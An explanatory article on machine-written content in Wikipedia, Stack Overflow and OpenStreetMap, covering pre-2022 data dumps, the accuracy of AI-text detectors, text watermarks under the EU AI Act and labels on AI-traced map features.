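Wikipedia's edit history keeps text that editors have replaced on the current pages. If an editor rewrites a paragraph from 2019 with a chatbot, the old version stays in the database, but someone who downloads only the current articles gets the new one. Developers have good reason to prefer the current articles, since the full history contains hundreds of nearly identical versions of popular pages. But a developer who trained each new model only on the latest download would be using less of the old text each year, at a pace set by how quickly editors rewrote it.

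The chain of models that Shumailov and colleagues trained also had no people adding new information or correcting errors. A Wikipedia editor who visits a library adds facts that no earlier model produced, and one who reverts a false claim acts as the checker in the example above. But most statements have no recorded check, so we don't know how much of the live encyclopedia has been checked or how well.

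Wikipedia is therefore more likely to lose unusual detail and odd phrasing, as models smooth one paragraph after another, than to decay into nonsense. This loss would be hard to notice on any single page. Developers who keep their old downloads and add new ones can largely avoid the runaway error seen in the replacement experiments. AI models have also improved greatly since 2022, even as machine text spread across the web, which makes the most alarming forecasts hard to believe. Model collapse is a good reason to keep the old copies, but a much weaker reason to think that AI development depends on them.

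### What a dated copy gives each project

Wikimedia regularly publishes downloadable copies of Wikipedia, called dumps, some with only the current text and others with every stored version. With a full-history dump from today, a researcher can rebuild most of the encyclopedia as it stood on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, by taking the last version of each page up to that date. Information boxes draw on separate template pages, which the researcher has to restore to the same date. Articles that administrators have deleted since then are missing from today's dump, but a dump saved in 2022 still has them.

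It also gives an independent check on the date. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are unreliable because anyone can easily change them. A checksum helps with this. A program calculates this short code from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. If several institutions recorded a dump's checksum in 2022, anyone can recalculate it now and see whether the file is the same. One participant in the Hacker News discussion wished that people had done this for all available data around 2015. A matching checksum proves that the text is old, but as Pant notes of digital signatures, it cannot make the contents true.

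OpenStreetMap offers a full-history file with the stored versions of its objects. Moving one of a road's points changes the road's shape without creating a new version of the road, so a program rebuilding an old map has to find the version of every point that was current on the chosen day. The end of 2022 is a less natural boundary for a map than for an encyclopedia, since programs were already tracing roads from aerial photographs. The history file is most useful for comparing dates, for example to show that a bridge appeared on the map between 2021 and 2023, or that nobody has edited a row of shops since 2015.

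Stack Exchange's dumps contain questions, answers, votes and earlier versions of posts under a licence that permits reuse with credit. A copy from September 2022 predates every ChatGPT answer on Stack Overflow. Such a copy is especially valuable for Stack Overflow because its answers have no footnotes.

### Who can get at the old copies

For years, anyone could download Stack Exchange's data dumps from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of websites and files. In 2023 the company stopped publishing new ones, which many users saw as an attempt to make AI developers pay for volunteers' work. It resumed after users protested. In July 2024 it moved new dumps to its own site, where users have to log in and confirm that they do not want the file for training a language model.

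The company that runs Stack Overflow has an understandable reason to restrict new data dumps, since chatbots trained on its answers compete with the site. But contributors wrote under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work, and they were promised the dumps partly as a safeguard in case the company closed the site or changed its terms. The older dumps on the Internet Archive still provide that safeguard, because the company has little control over copies that thousands of people already hold.

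Burden and colleagues are more concerned about data that the public never had. Firms that ran email, messaging or photo storage before 2022 hold huge private collections of human-made material, which a newcomer cannot now assemble at any price. The open projects are an exception, because a two-person start-up can download the same 2022 Wikipedia as Google. They reduce the established firms' advantage a little, provided the old files stay online. Somebody has to pay to keep them there, and heavy use can strain the host. In a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* paper described AI start-ups "hammering the Internet Archive for training data".

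To widen access, Burden and colleagues propose a "data trustee", an independent body that would store whatever pre-2022 data it could obtain and let developers train on it, possibly for a fee that depended on commercial use. They acknowledge that a central store would be a target for hackers and could be deliberately contaminated. It would also have to stay trustworthy for decades. Several separate libraries with matching checksums would be harder to corrupt than one trustee.

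Privacy is mainly a problem for email and messages, but it affects public archives too. An old Wikipedia dump may contain a false accusation against a living person that administrators have since removed from public view. Keeping every old copy open to everyone would keep the accusation public.

It is hard to say how much developers would pay for guaranteed human text. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that in July 2026 the book database company ISBNdb was advertising printed books to AI companies as free of machine writing. Nine days after that report, ISBNdb posted a notice about the service, which it had withdrawn. The company called the offer "a test of market interest" and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training, 404 Media later reported.

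### What the old copies get wrong

Text saved before ChatGPT's release can't have come from ChatGPT, but a person didn't necessarily write it. Bots had written nearly all of the Cebuano Wikipedia by 2022, and a dated copy preserves their articles too. News archives have the same problem. Pant points out that the Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by 2015. A few contributors may also have used earlier language models, which OpenAI had offered to developers since 2020.

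An early date also does not make a statement correct. A copy from November 2022 still gives the skyscraper at 70 Pine Street three extra floors. That number came from a vandal, and no language model had touched the text. Bayer later corrected the live article, and a chatbot helped to find the error.

Correct statements cause a different problem, because some of them go out of date. In November 2022, Wikipedia could correctly describe China as the world's most populous country, and an editor could have verified this against the United Nations' population figures. By the UN's estimates, India overtook China in April 2023. The sentence in the stored copy is still human-written and still matches its 2022 source, but someone who uses it as a reference in 2026 will mark "India" as an error and accept "China".

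An old copy is an excellent source for questions about the time it was made, such as which country had the most people in November 2022, because the answers don't change. But most people who consult an encyclopedia or a map want to know how things are now. An old Stack Overflow answer may name a command that developers have since removed, and a 2022 map may show a petrol station that has closed.

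Yearly copies would keep the archive up to date, but each would contain more unmarked machine text than the last. Burden and colleagues suggest that data from 2024 might still be clean enough for training, and that future tools may be able to remove the relatively crude machine text of that period. They do not expect this to work for later years.

The old and new copies are more useful together. A program can compare the 2022 and 2026 versions of an article and list the sentences that changed, so that volunteers with little time can check those first. In the article on China, the list would include the population ranking but not a shop count from 2009 that nobody has ever updated.

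## Can machine-written text be recognised when nobody labelled it?

A lost label would matter much less if people could recognise machine-written text from the words alone. Bans would be easier to enforce, and researchers could remove the machine-written parts from copies of Wikipedia made after 2022. Detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, already work well on whole articles that a chatbot wrote and nobody edited. They work much less well on paragraphs that a model continued or sentences that it rephrased, and a good deal of the AI use on Wikipedia is of that kind.

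### How detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect thousands of texts known to be written by people or by language models, and train a program to tell the two apart. The program learns whatever distinguishes them, such as word choice, sentence patterns or formatting. Pangram, the commercial detector that Wiki Education uses, works this way. Its results depend on the examples its developers chose, so it may do worse on text from a new model or on an unfamiliar kind of writing.

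Other methods, which researchers call zero-shot, need no such examples. A language model builds sentences out of words to which it gives a high probability, so a second language model will usually find its output easy to predict. Binoculars, a free detector, measures this with two models and calculates a score for each text:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Perplexity, the measure used in the model-collapse experiments, is low when a text is predictable. Cross-perplexity measures how unpredictable one model's next-word predictions are to another model. Dividing perplexity by cross-perplexity adjusts for the text's subject. For example, an article about an obscure mineral contains many unlikely words whether a person or a machine wrote it, and those words raise both numbers.

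Suppose a chatbot and a local historian each write an article about the same bridge, and both articles have a cross-perplexity of 20. The chatbot's article has a perplexity of 10 and the historian's has 18, so their Binoculars scores are 0.77 and 0.96. A detector that flags everything below 0.9 will flag only the chatbot's article. These numbers are invented, and real scores for human and machine text overlap. Binoculars also tends to flag human text from its models' training data, which includes Wikipedia, because the models predict that text easily.

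Whoever runs a detector has to choose the threshold for flagging text. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged) but lets more machine-written text through.

Every detector faces this trade-off when human and machine text are alike. Total variation distance, d, measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set, and d is the largest possible gap between the two probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of machine-written texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most d. If d is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts can catch at most 21 per cent of machine texts. On an equal mixture of the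 two, no detector could be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

The size of d depends on how much freedom the model had. A chatbot given only a title determines the structure, the emphasis and nearly every word. If an editor asks it to make one biased sentence neutral, most of the words have to stay, and many people would have made the same change. A longer passage also provides more evidence because it contains more choices.

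### Detecting the edits people actually make

*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the kinds of task for which Wikipedia editors say they use language models. Six models produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese by writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph that a person had begun, summarising an article for its introduction, or rewriting biased text neutrally. For the two paragraph tasks, the models received relevant source material and questions about the content, so their versions were much closer to the human ones than text a chatbot composed freely would be.

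The team tried twelve detectors. Accuracy was lower on the editing tasks than on generic articles, by up to 32 per cent for zero-shot methods, 20 per cent for ready-made detectors and 10 per cent for classifiers that the team had trained on the task in question. The 20 per cent figure looks too low, because all four ready-made detectors were right more than 93 per cent of the time on generic English articles and between 47 and 73 per cent of the time on the editing tasks, a fall of at least 20 points.

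Average accuracy on the English texts varied widely by task. Half of the texts were human-written, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot, using a model's word probabilities | Zero-shot, other methods | Classifiers trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 54.1% | 62.7% | 86.8% |
| Continuing a paragraph | 51.1% | 55.1% | 85.3% |
| Summary of an article | 57.6% | 64.7% | 90.9% |
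| Neutral rewrite of a sentence | 51.5% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| Neutral rewrite of a paragraph | 56.4% | 61.6% | 79.7% |

Methods based on word probabilities were close to useless on paragraphs that a human began and a machine continued, probably because the human opening obscures the statistical pattern. Nearly every method failed on single sentences. Summaries were the easiest to detect, since the introductions of Wikipedia articles have a distinctive style with many features for a trained classifier to compare.

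Quaremba and colleagues also found that training carries over in only one direction, from editing tasks to generic text. Their best classifier, after training on English editing tasks, averaged 89.7 per cent across a set of tests that included generic Wikipedia articles, news and reviews. The same program trained on generic text never exceeded 73.3 per cent on the editing tasks. It had learned to rely heavily on superficial features, such as section-heading symbols, that are missing from a single paragraph. Training on one editing task did not prepare it well for the others either. A classifier trained only on summaries averaged 72.1 per cent on the remaining English tasks, and two of the other three single-task versions did little better than chance. A developer who wants a dependable detector for Wikipedia therefore has to train it on a mixture of editing tasks.

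The benchmark leaves out Pangram and GPTZero, the commercial detectors most often used on Wikipedia, and it includes no translations. Its six models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind those of late 2026. The benchmark is still strong evidence that a 95 per cent score on another test does not justify trusting a detector, since that score probably came from whole articles generated from a one-line prompt.

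### How much of Wikipedia is machine-written

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of machine-written content from 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They compared these with 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when very few people wrote with language models. They set the thresholds of two detectors so that each would flag about 1 per cent of the older articles. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4 per cent), and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3 per cent).

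Subtracting the expected 1 per cent of false positives from GPTZero's figure leaves 4.4 per cent. Brooks and colleagues call this a lower bound because they did not adjust for machine-written articles that the detectors missed. To estimate how many were missed, they would have had to imitate all the ways contributors use language models, including mixtures of human and machine writing.

Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles. If each had flagged articles at random, they would have overlapped on about five. Among the older articles, GPTZero wrongly flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with no overlap. Agreement is therefore much better evidence of machine writing than either flag alone. But an editor who acted only on agreement would ignore 111 of GPTZero's 156 flags, most of which were probably correct.

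Of the 45 articles the researchers examined, eight promoted a business, website or other organisation. One described a British estate that was for sale. In three others, the contributor had openly documented a translation. Translations also distorted the Italian results. Binoculars flagged 57 articles that one contributor had translated from French, while GPTZero flagged none of them. Whether such an article counts as machine-written depends on the purpose. A linguist would want to exclude it, while a reader may care only whether the French original was accurate.

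Pangram's developers and WikiProject AI Cleanup later put the share much higher, at about 20 per cent of new English articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16 per cent in early 2026. The rise from 5 to 20 per cent is partly due to a change in method, because the later estimate used a different detector and included drafts, which are unfinished pages, many of which never become articles.

Nobody knows whether the later fall is real. The English Wikipedia told editors in November 2025 not to generate new articles from scratch, which may have discouraged some of them. But contributors may also have moved to newer models whose prose Pangram recognises less often, or put their text through one of the many websites that promise to make AI writing look human. A detector's count would fall in either case. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, c is the share of them that the detector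 catches and f is its false positive rate, then

share flagged = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

A detector that catches 95 per cent of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones will flag about 20 per cent of all pages when the true share is 20 per cent. If it later flags 15.5 per cent, the true share may have fallen to a little over 15 per cent, or it may have stayed the same while the catch rate fell to 73 per cent. To tell which happened, someone would need a sample of recent pages whose origin they knew for certain, and Wiki Education has conceded that it cannot estimate how much Pangram misses.

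The evidence about Pangram's false positives is better. Sage Ross recalled on a September 2026 panel that when Wiki Education checked past student work, Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). That is a good result, but the false positive rate may still be above zero. If Pangram checked 600 older articles and flagged none, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Those students had also never read a chatbot's prose. People now pick up some of its habits, so a rate measured on writing from 2021 may be too low for writing from 2026.

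### How often an accusation is right

Before removing a flagged paragraph, an editor wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. This probability is the detector's precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, and it depends on how common machine-generated texts are among those checked.

If a judge, human or program, is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds of text, and 5 per cent of 1,000 new articles are machine-written, the judge catches 45 of the 50 machine-written articles and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 human-written ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32 per cent. If 20 per cent of the articles are machine-written, a judge with the same accuracy catches 180 and wrongly flags 80, and precision rises to 69 per cent.

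WikiProject AI Cleanup's *Guide*, which tells volunteers how to find and repair machine-written passages, miscalculates how often experts accuse editors falsely. It cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and infers that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. But the number of false accusations also depends on how many pages are machine-made. If the expert is 90 per cent accurate on both kinds of text, about one of the ten accusations would be false when half of all pages are machine-made, about three when a fifth are, and nearly seven when a twentieth are.

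The experts in that research did better than the guide's round figure. They recognised 90 per cent of the machine-written texts and misjudged 3.3 per cent of the human ones, according to *Signs of AI writing*, WikiProject AI Cleanup's list of typical features. At those rates, 59 per cent of flagged pages would be machine-made if a twentieth of all pages were, and 87 per cent if a fifth were. The claim about one false accusation in ten is therefore roughly right for a month like those of late 2025, although the reasoning behind it is still mistaken.

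| Machine text caught / human text wrongly flagged | Precision if 5% is machine-made | If 20% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 95% / 5% | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 90% / 3.3% | 59% | 87% | 96% |
| 90% / 1% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

In the table, the chance that a flag is correct depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching 95 instead of 90 per cent of machine-written texts would hardly matter by itself, but cutting the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged from 10 to 1 per cent makes most of a judge's flags right instead of wrong. According to the guide, the best detectors are more than 95 per cent accurate, but an editor cannot work out from a single accuracy figure which row of the table applies.

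Most people are also not experts, and participants who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance. In another experiment on the project's list, readers of German theses correctly identified 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones. If 20 per cent of theses were machine-made, about 28 per cent of those the readers flagged as AI would be, which is not much more than the 20 per cent expected from picking at random.

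Cleanup volunteers search for suspicious phrases first, so the pages they find contain a higher share of machine text than Wikipedia as a whole. This improves their precision only if they then use other evidence to judge each page. Someone who finds a page because it contains "stands as a testament" and then labels it machine-written because of that phrase has counted the same clue twice.

How much a detector's precision matters depends on what happens after it flags a text. During the 2023 dispute between moderators and the company over Stack Overflow's ban, people were losing their accounts. A false flag does far less harm if it only leads a volunteer to check a footnote, which may turn out to be wrong anyway. Wiki Education defends its use of the detector Pangram on these grounds, because flagged text is very likely to fail a check against its sources. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at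 Boston College whose students write for Wikipedia, told the September panel that he could always find some way in which flagged text failed. He knew which passages were flagged and presumably read them more sceptically, but the citations still had to be wrong for him to find faults in them.

### What volunteers look for

*Signs of AI writing* describes features that editors have repeatedly seen in machine-written contributions. Many arise because models replace specific facts with general praise, which is more common in their training data. The inventor of a train coupling, for example, may become "a revolutionary titan of industry". In September 2024, someone added to the article on Catalonia's statistical institute that its foundation marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". People wrote similar sentences before 2022, so volunteers look for several signs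 together.

The signs of machine-written text change as the models change. Prose that overuses "delve" probably dates from 2023 or early 2024. By October 2026, the most common signs in new text included Markdown (a formatting code that chatbots use but Wikipedia does not), edit summaries evidently written by a model, disclaimers about which sources were available, and stock remarks about a subject's media coverage. Publishing a list of signs also helps people avoid detection, because a contributor can ask a chatbot to leave out everything on it. WikiProject AI Cleanup asks editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem. Removing bold type from an unsupported paragraph does not supply the missing support, and it makes the paragraph harder to find.

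Volunteers can also look at how quickly an account adds text. Brooks and colleagues describe a user who created three articles on Albanian history in one day, all of which both detectors flagged. Speed alone is weak evidence, since people may spend weeks preparing articles offline and publish them in one evening. It is stronger evidence when the account used to add text slowly and in small amounts.

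The most dependable clue is the date of the edit that introduced a passage. The guide tells volunteers to find that edit and check that it dates from 2023 or later before accusing anyone. A chatbot almost certainly did not write text added before 2023, and volunteers can rule one out for text added before 2018. Volunteers who search for phrases typical of chatbots will find "startlingly often" that the text is too old.

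Dating a passage takes a few minutes and can greatly improve precision. It requires the edit history, so a detector that uses only the current text cannot do it. Suppose a search for a phrase finds 100 passages, of which 30 are machine-made, and 60 of the others can be dated to before 2023. Removing those 60 raises the machine-made share from 30 to 75 per cent. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time, using evidence other than the phrase, would then have a precision of 96 per cent instead of 79.

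However, this date only shows when the text was added to this page. If someone copies a paragraph from a 2010 article into a new one, the new page's history shows the day it was copied, and a volunteer may suspect a chatbot of writing prose that is older than chatbots. Searching for the same words elsewhere on Wikipedia will usually reveal the older copy.

A flag can also implicate the wrong person when that person has copied text, as happened on the practice pages that Pangram flagged, or has edited an article that already contained machine-written text. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the September panel that she handles flags on student work "very carefully", and that some had led back to text already in the articles her students were editing. Only the edit history shows who contributed each sentence, so a detector that receives a whole page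 cannot attribute the text it flags.

### Marking text as the model writes it

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company places in a model's output so that a matching program can later identify the text without guessing from its style. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version Anthropic uses in its Claude models, which is based on a technique published by Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, a language model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. The choices still look random to readers, but anyone with the key can test whether a text matches the choices the key would produce.

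As a simplified example, suppose a passage has 40 places where either of two words would fit, and the key selects one of them for each place. The watermarked passage will contain the selected word in all 40 places, while a text by anyone else will contain it in about 20 by chance. If the detector requires at least 28 matches, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of other texts.

Suppose somebody now changes a quarter of the words at random. A choice still follows the key only if the chosen word and the preceding words it depended on are all unchanged. If it depended on four preceding words, the probability of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent. Roughly ten of the 40 choices still follow the key, and about half of the other 30 match it by chance. That makes 25 matches, too few for the detector, although three-quarters of the words are still the model's.

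Editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its watermark, textGrain, at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. In unedited writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of passages of roughly 150 words and 95 per cent of passages twice as long. Once a quarter of the words had changed, it found the watermark in only 17 per cent of passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of wording.

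### The European marking duty

Both companies introduced their watermarks because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the article has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can identify it. Systems already on the market have a transition period. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

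OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default, though businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks as early technology "with significant limitations". Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to restrict the watermark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had also added the watermark to many of its older models by November.

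Article 50 also requires some publishers to tell readers about AI-generated text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that the duty covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had genuine, documented human review under someone legally responsible for publishing it. The duty will probably have little effect on Wikipedia, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as most volunteers do. Most contributors therefore need not add a visible label, and any marks on the encyclopedia's text will have come from the AI companies' software.

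An editor will have trouble getting a detector for these marks. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic accepts applications from a wider range of groups, including fact-checkers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, so a Wikimedia association might qualify, but an individual volunteer probably would not. Each detector also finds only its own company's mark. On 2 December 2026, the French company Mistral presented another system in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, with its own secret keys and a detection rate of 91 to 95 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Someone checking a paragraph of unknown origin would therefore have to try one detector after another. The European Commission (2026) is studying marking techniques it calls promising, and its criteria include a single detection method that works for every provider.

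### What a watermark leaves open

Text may be machine-written even if no detector finds a watermark. It may come from an older model or from one that somebody runs on their own computer without a watermark, or it may be too short to test. Rewriting or translation may also have destroyed the watermark. Running the text through a second model that adds no watermark is enough to remove the first one, so watermarks mainly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything, as The Next Web (2026) points out. After a thorough rewrite, the detector cannot show that a model supplied the facts, their order or the footnotes, which are what a volunteer most needs to check.

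A detected watermark is also ambiguous. It indicates that Claude was probably involved, but Claude may have written the text, heavily edited someone else's or translated it. A translation carries the watermark throughout, because the model chose every word. The English Wikipedia allows translations that an editor has properly reviewed but does not allow generated articles, and both would test positive. Light proofreading, which is also allowed, may leave too few of the model's words for a watermark to be detectable. A false positive rate would help editors decide how far to trust a positive result, but Anthropic had not published one by late August.

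Unlike most places where watermarked text ends up, Wikipedia keeps the version that the contributor first saved. Other editors gradually reword a paragraph until the watermark is gone from the current article, so a volunteer with access to a detector should test the first version in the edit history. This finds watermarks that later edits removed and links the text to the account that added it. It does not help if the contributor reworded the chatbot's answer before saving.

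Watermarking would help Stack Overflow and OpenStreetMap less than Wikipedia. Code on Stack Overflow often has to be exact, so a watermark can go in the surrounding explanation and the code comments but hardly in the commands themselves. An OpenStreetMap label such as `highway=residential` leaves no choice of words, so it has no room for a watermark. Recognising a road that a program traced from an aerial photograph takes other evidence, such as the labels that the mapping software attached during upload.

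## How well labels have lasted in OpenStreetMap

Since about 2017, OpenStreetMap mappers have been adding roads and buildings that image-recognition models found in aerial and satellite images, often with a label that identifies them as machine-detected. OpenStreetMap therefore has a longer record of labelled AI content than Wikipedia or Stack Overflow. This makes it a good test of whether labels are useful, since a label helps little if it disappears or becomes wrong once other people edit the object.

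Facebook (now Meta) began by mapping roads in Thailand and Indonesia, according to *PRIMJENA UMJETNE INTELIGENCIJE U GENERIRANJU ZGRADA U OpenStreetMapu* (Frančula, 2025), a Croatian summary of research on AI-generated buildings. Microsoft then produced building outlines for the United States, Canada, Tanzania and Uganda, and later mapped buildings in Kenya and Nigeria.

### How a machine-traced shape reaches the map

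A model estimates which pixels of an image show a road or a building, and software turns those pixels into lines or outlines. Mappers see the results as suggestions in an editing program such as Rapid (originally RapiD), which Facebook developed from iD, OpenStreetMap's usual web editor.

Rapid displays the suggested roads in magenta over the image. According to Facebook's *General Questions about Map With AI*, last updated in 2022, the mapper has to select each road and click "use this feature" before working on it. They can then move the road, connect it to others or change its type, and the program flags likely errors, such as a road shorter than 20 metres. Outside organised mapping projects, Facebook limited mappers to 50 AI-generated roads per session. When the mapper uploads the work, the changeset lists Rapid as the editor, and each AI-generated road has its own source tag.

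Microsoft's buildings get the tag `source=microsoft/BuildingFootprints`, whether the mapper uses Rapid or an add-on for JOSM, a desktop editor.

A single tag has to cover information that may come from several sources. Facebook's models find roads and guess their types, which the company described as much harder. A mapper may keep the model's line, correct the type and add a name from a street sign. More specific labels, such as `source:geometry` and `source:name`, can record these origins separately, but one mapper thought adding them for every detail would be "a headache".

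### From objects to changesets

Mappers originally put source tags on individual objects. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:source*, they now typically label the whole changeset instead. The project has never officially abolished the older practice. Mappers debated doing so in January 2013 but could not agree.

The main argument for labelling changesets rather than objects is that mappers change an object's data piece by piece. One mapper pointed out on the discussion page *Talk:Key:source* that an object's source tag can remain after others have replaced everything that came from that source. A changeset label stays attached to the version it describes.

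However, a changeset's source label describes the whole upload. Suppose a mapper accepts 30 of Microsoft's building outlines, draws five more buildings from aerial photographs and adds the name of a school they have visited. If they upload everything together and list all three sources, nobody can tell from the label which five buildings a person drew. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *ChangesetKey:source* recommends a separate upload for each source. Some mappers do this, but another mapper said their changesets may have up to four sources, so they also label each new object. Facebook tagged every AI-generated road for the same reason.

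Later edits affect the two kinds of label differently.

| What a later mapper does | Source tag on the object | Label on the original changeset |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every corner of a building | Stays, although the model's outline is gone | Stays with the old version |
| Splits a road in two | Normally appears on both halves | Remains in the history of only one half |
| Deletes a building and draws it again | Missing from the new building | Remains only in the deleted building's history |
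| Removes the source tag | Missing from the current map but kept in the history | Unaffected |

Mappers routinely split roads, for example when the speed limit changes halfway along one. One part keeps the original ID and history, while the other becomes a new object whose history begins with the changeset of the person who split it, even if the line is exactly where a model drew it. Similarly, when someone copies machine-translated sentences into another Wikipedia article, that article's history attributes them to the person who copied them.

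An object tag can therefore remain after the machine's work is gone, while a changeset label can stop being visible before anyone has altered that work. Changeset labels are also harder to find. To see one from the iD editor, a mapper has to follow a link to the object's page and then another to the changeset. Developers who download the map get the object tags with it, but the changeset labels come in a separate file.

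### Twenty million labelled buildings

*AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap* (Fila, Štampach and Herfort, 2025) used object tags to count AI-generated buildings worldwide. It found 20,267,542 on 1 January 2024, or 3.45 per cent of about 587 million buildings. More than ten million were in the United States, which together with Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya had about three-quarters of the AI-generated total.

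AI-generated buildings were more common in countries with large populations and high death rates from natural disasters. GIScience Blog's *New Paper "AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap"*, a summary from Heidelberg University, adds that their number was unrelated to a country's level of development or the size of its mapping community. Companies and aid projects choose where to map, so many AI-generated buildings can appear where few local people map.

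Fila and colleagues concluded that the tags recommended by data providers work well for identifying AI-generated buildings. Some of the tags were several years old by then, which is encouraging for supporters of labels. But a search for a tag finds only the buildings that still have it, so the count of 20 million is a minimum. A count on a single date also doesn't show how many labels mappers had removed. A researcher could test this directly with OpenStreetMap's full-history file by listing every building that once had the Microsoft tag and checking how many still do.

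The labels worked less well for roads. In *Global and regional level of use of buildings and roads*, a 2023 conference presentation, Fila and colleagues identified AI-generated roads partly by hashtags such as `#mapwithai`. By that measure, these made up about 15 per cent of the length of new roads in both 2021 and 2022. But a hashtag applies to a whole changeset, so the figure could include roads that people had drawn by hand and uploaded with the machine-made ones. The 2025 study left roads out because the researchers could not reliably identify the AI-generated ones, even though Facebook had promised a source tag on each of them.

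Fila and colleagues also found in their 2025 study that, in most countries, mappers modified AI-generated buildings less often than others. GIScience Blog compares this pattern with humanitarian mapping, in which volunteers map an area quickly after a disaster and seldom return. The 2025 result is better evidence of neglect than the figures in the group's earlier presentation, where AI-generated buildings made up 14.8 per cent of new buildings in the first half of 2023 but only 4.2 per cent of edited ones. Most existing buildings were not AI-generated, so most edits would affect other buildings even if mappers treated both kinds alike. The 4.2 per cent is also slightly more than the AI-generated share of all buildings six months later.

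If nobody has edited a building since its upload, its label is still accurate. So the labels may have lasted partly because few people have edited the buildings.

The researchers checked the quality of Microsoft's building data in one part of Nigeria, the only location for which they had suitable reference data. The buildings in the dataset generally existed, but the model had missed a significant number of others. A mapper who only accepts suggestions would leave those missed buildings off the map.

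In the same area, mappers had modified 82 per cent of Microsoft's buildings after adding them. Frančula takes this as a sign that contributors actively check and adjust the outlines. That is good for the map, but it makes the label less exact. A building tagged `microsoft/BuildingFootprints` might have the model's outline with one corner moved, or one that a mapper has completely redrawn.

### Recognising machine-traced shapes without a label

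If machine-traced shapes differed enough from hand-drawn ones, researchers could identify them even after a label had gone. Memduhoğlu (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Classification of AI-Generated and Human-Mapped Buildings in OpenStreetMap*, using more than nine million building outlines from 15 cities. The study measured 32 features of each outline, such as its size, number of corners and how close its angles were to 90 degrees, and trained classifiers on about a million buildings.

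AI-labelled buildings had more right angles and more evenly spaced corners than the others. The best classifier correctly identified 82.9 per cent of them, but it also misclassified 34 per cent of the human-mapped buildings as AI-generated. Many buildings are rectangular, and a careful person draws a rectangle much as a program does.

An error rate of 34 per cent makes the classifier almost useless in a city with few AI-generated buildings. In Berlin, 0.15 per cent of buildings had AI labels. Among 10,000 buildings there, the classifier would catch about 12 of the 15 with labels and wrongly flag about 3,400 others. In Cairo, where 15.7 per cent of buildings had AI labels, about 31 per cent of its flags would be correct. These figures assume the same error rates everywhere, although the classifier did better in some regions than in others. The study had no independent record of who drew what,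 so some of the apparent errors may be AI-generated buildings without a label.

The spacing of points along a road is another clue. People tend to place points close together at bends and far apart on straight stretches, while a program may space them more evenly. In an invented example, a program leaves gaps of 9, 10, 11 and 10 metres between points, and a person leaves gaps of 5, 40, 10 and 65 metres. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the gaps vary, is 7 per cent of the average gap for the program and 81 per cent for the person. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* used variation in point density as a clue and found that Microsoft's roads were uniform and volunteers' roads much more variable.

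That difference shrinks once people start editing. If a mapper accepts the program's road and deletes the unnecessary points on the straight stretches, the gaps between the remaining points will look like a person's work, even though the program found and traced the road.

*Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (Andorful, Herfort and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machine learning could recognise AI-assisted roads after mappers had added them. The roads were in Malaysia and Tanzania, according to *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap* (Frančula, 2026). HeiGIT, the Heidelberg mapping institute where some of the team work, reports in its summary, *New Paper "Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping"*, that the models did best on purely human or purely machine-made data and worse on real edits, in which mappers had worked on the machine's suggestions.

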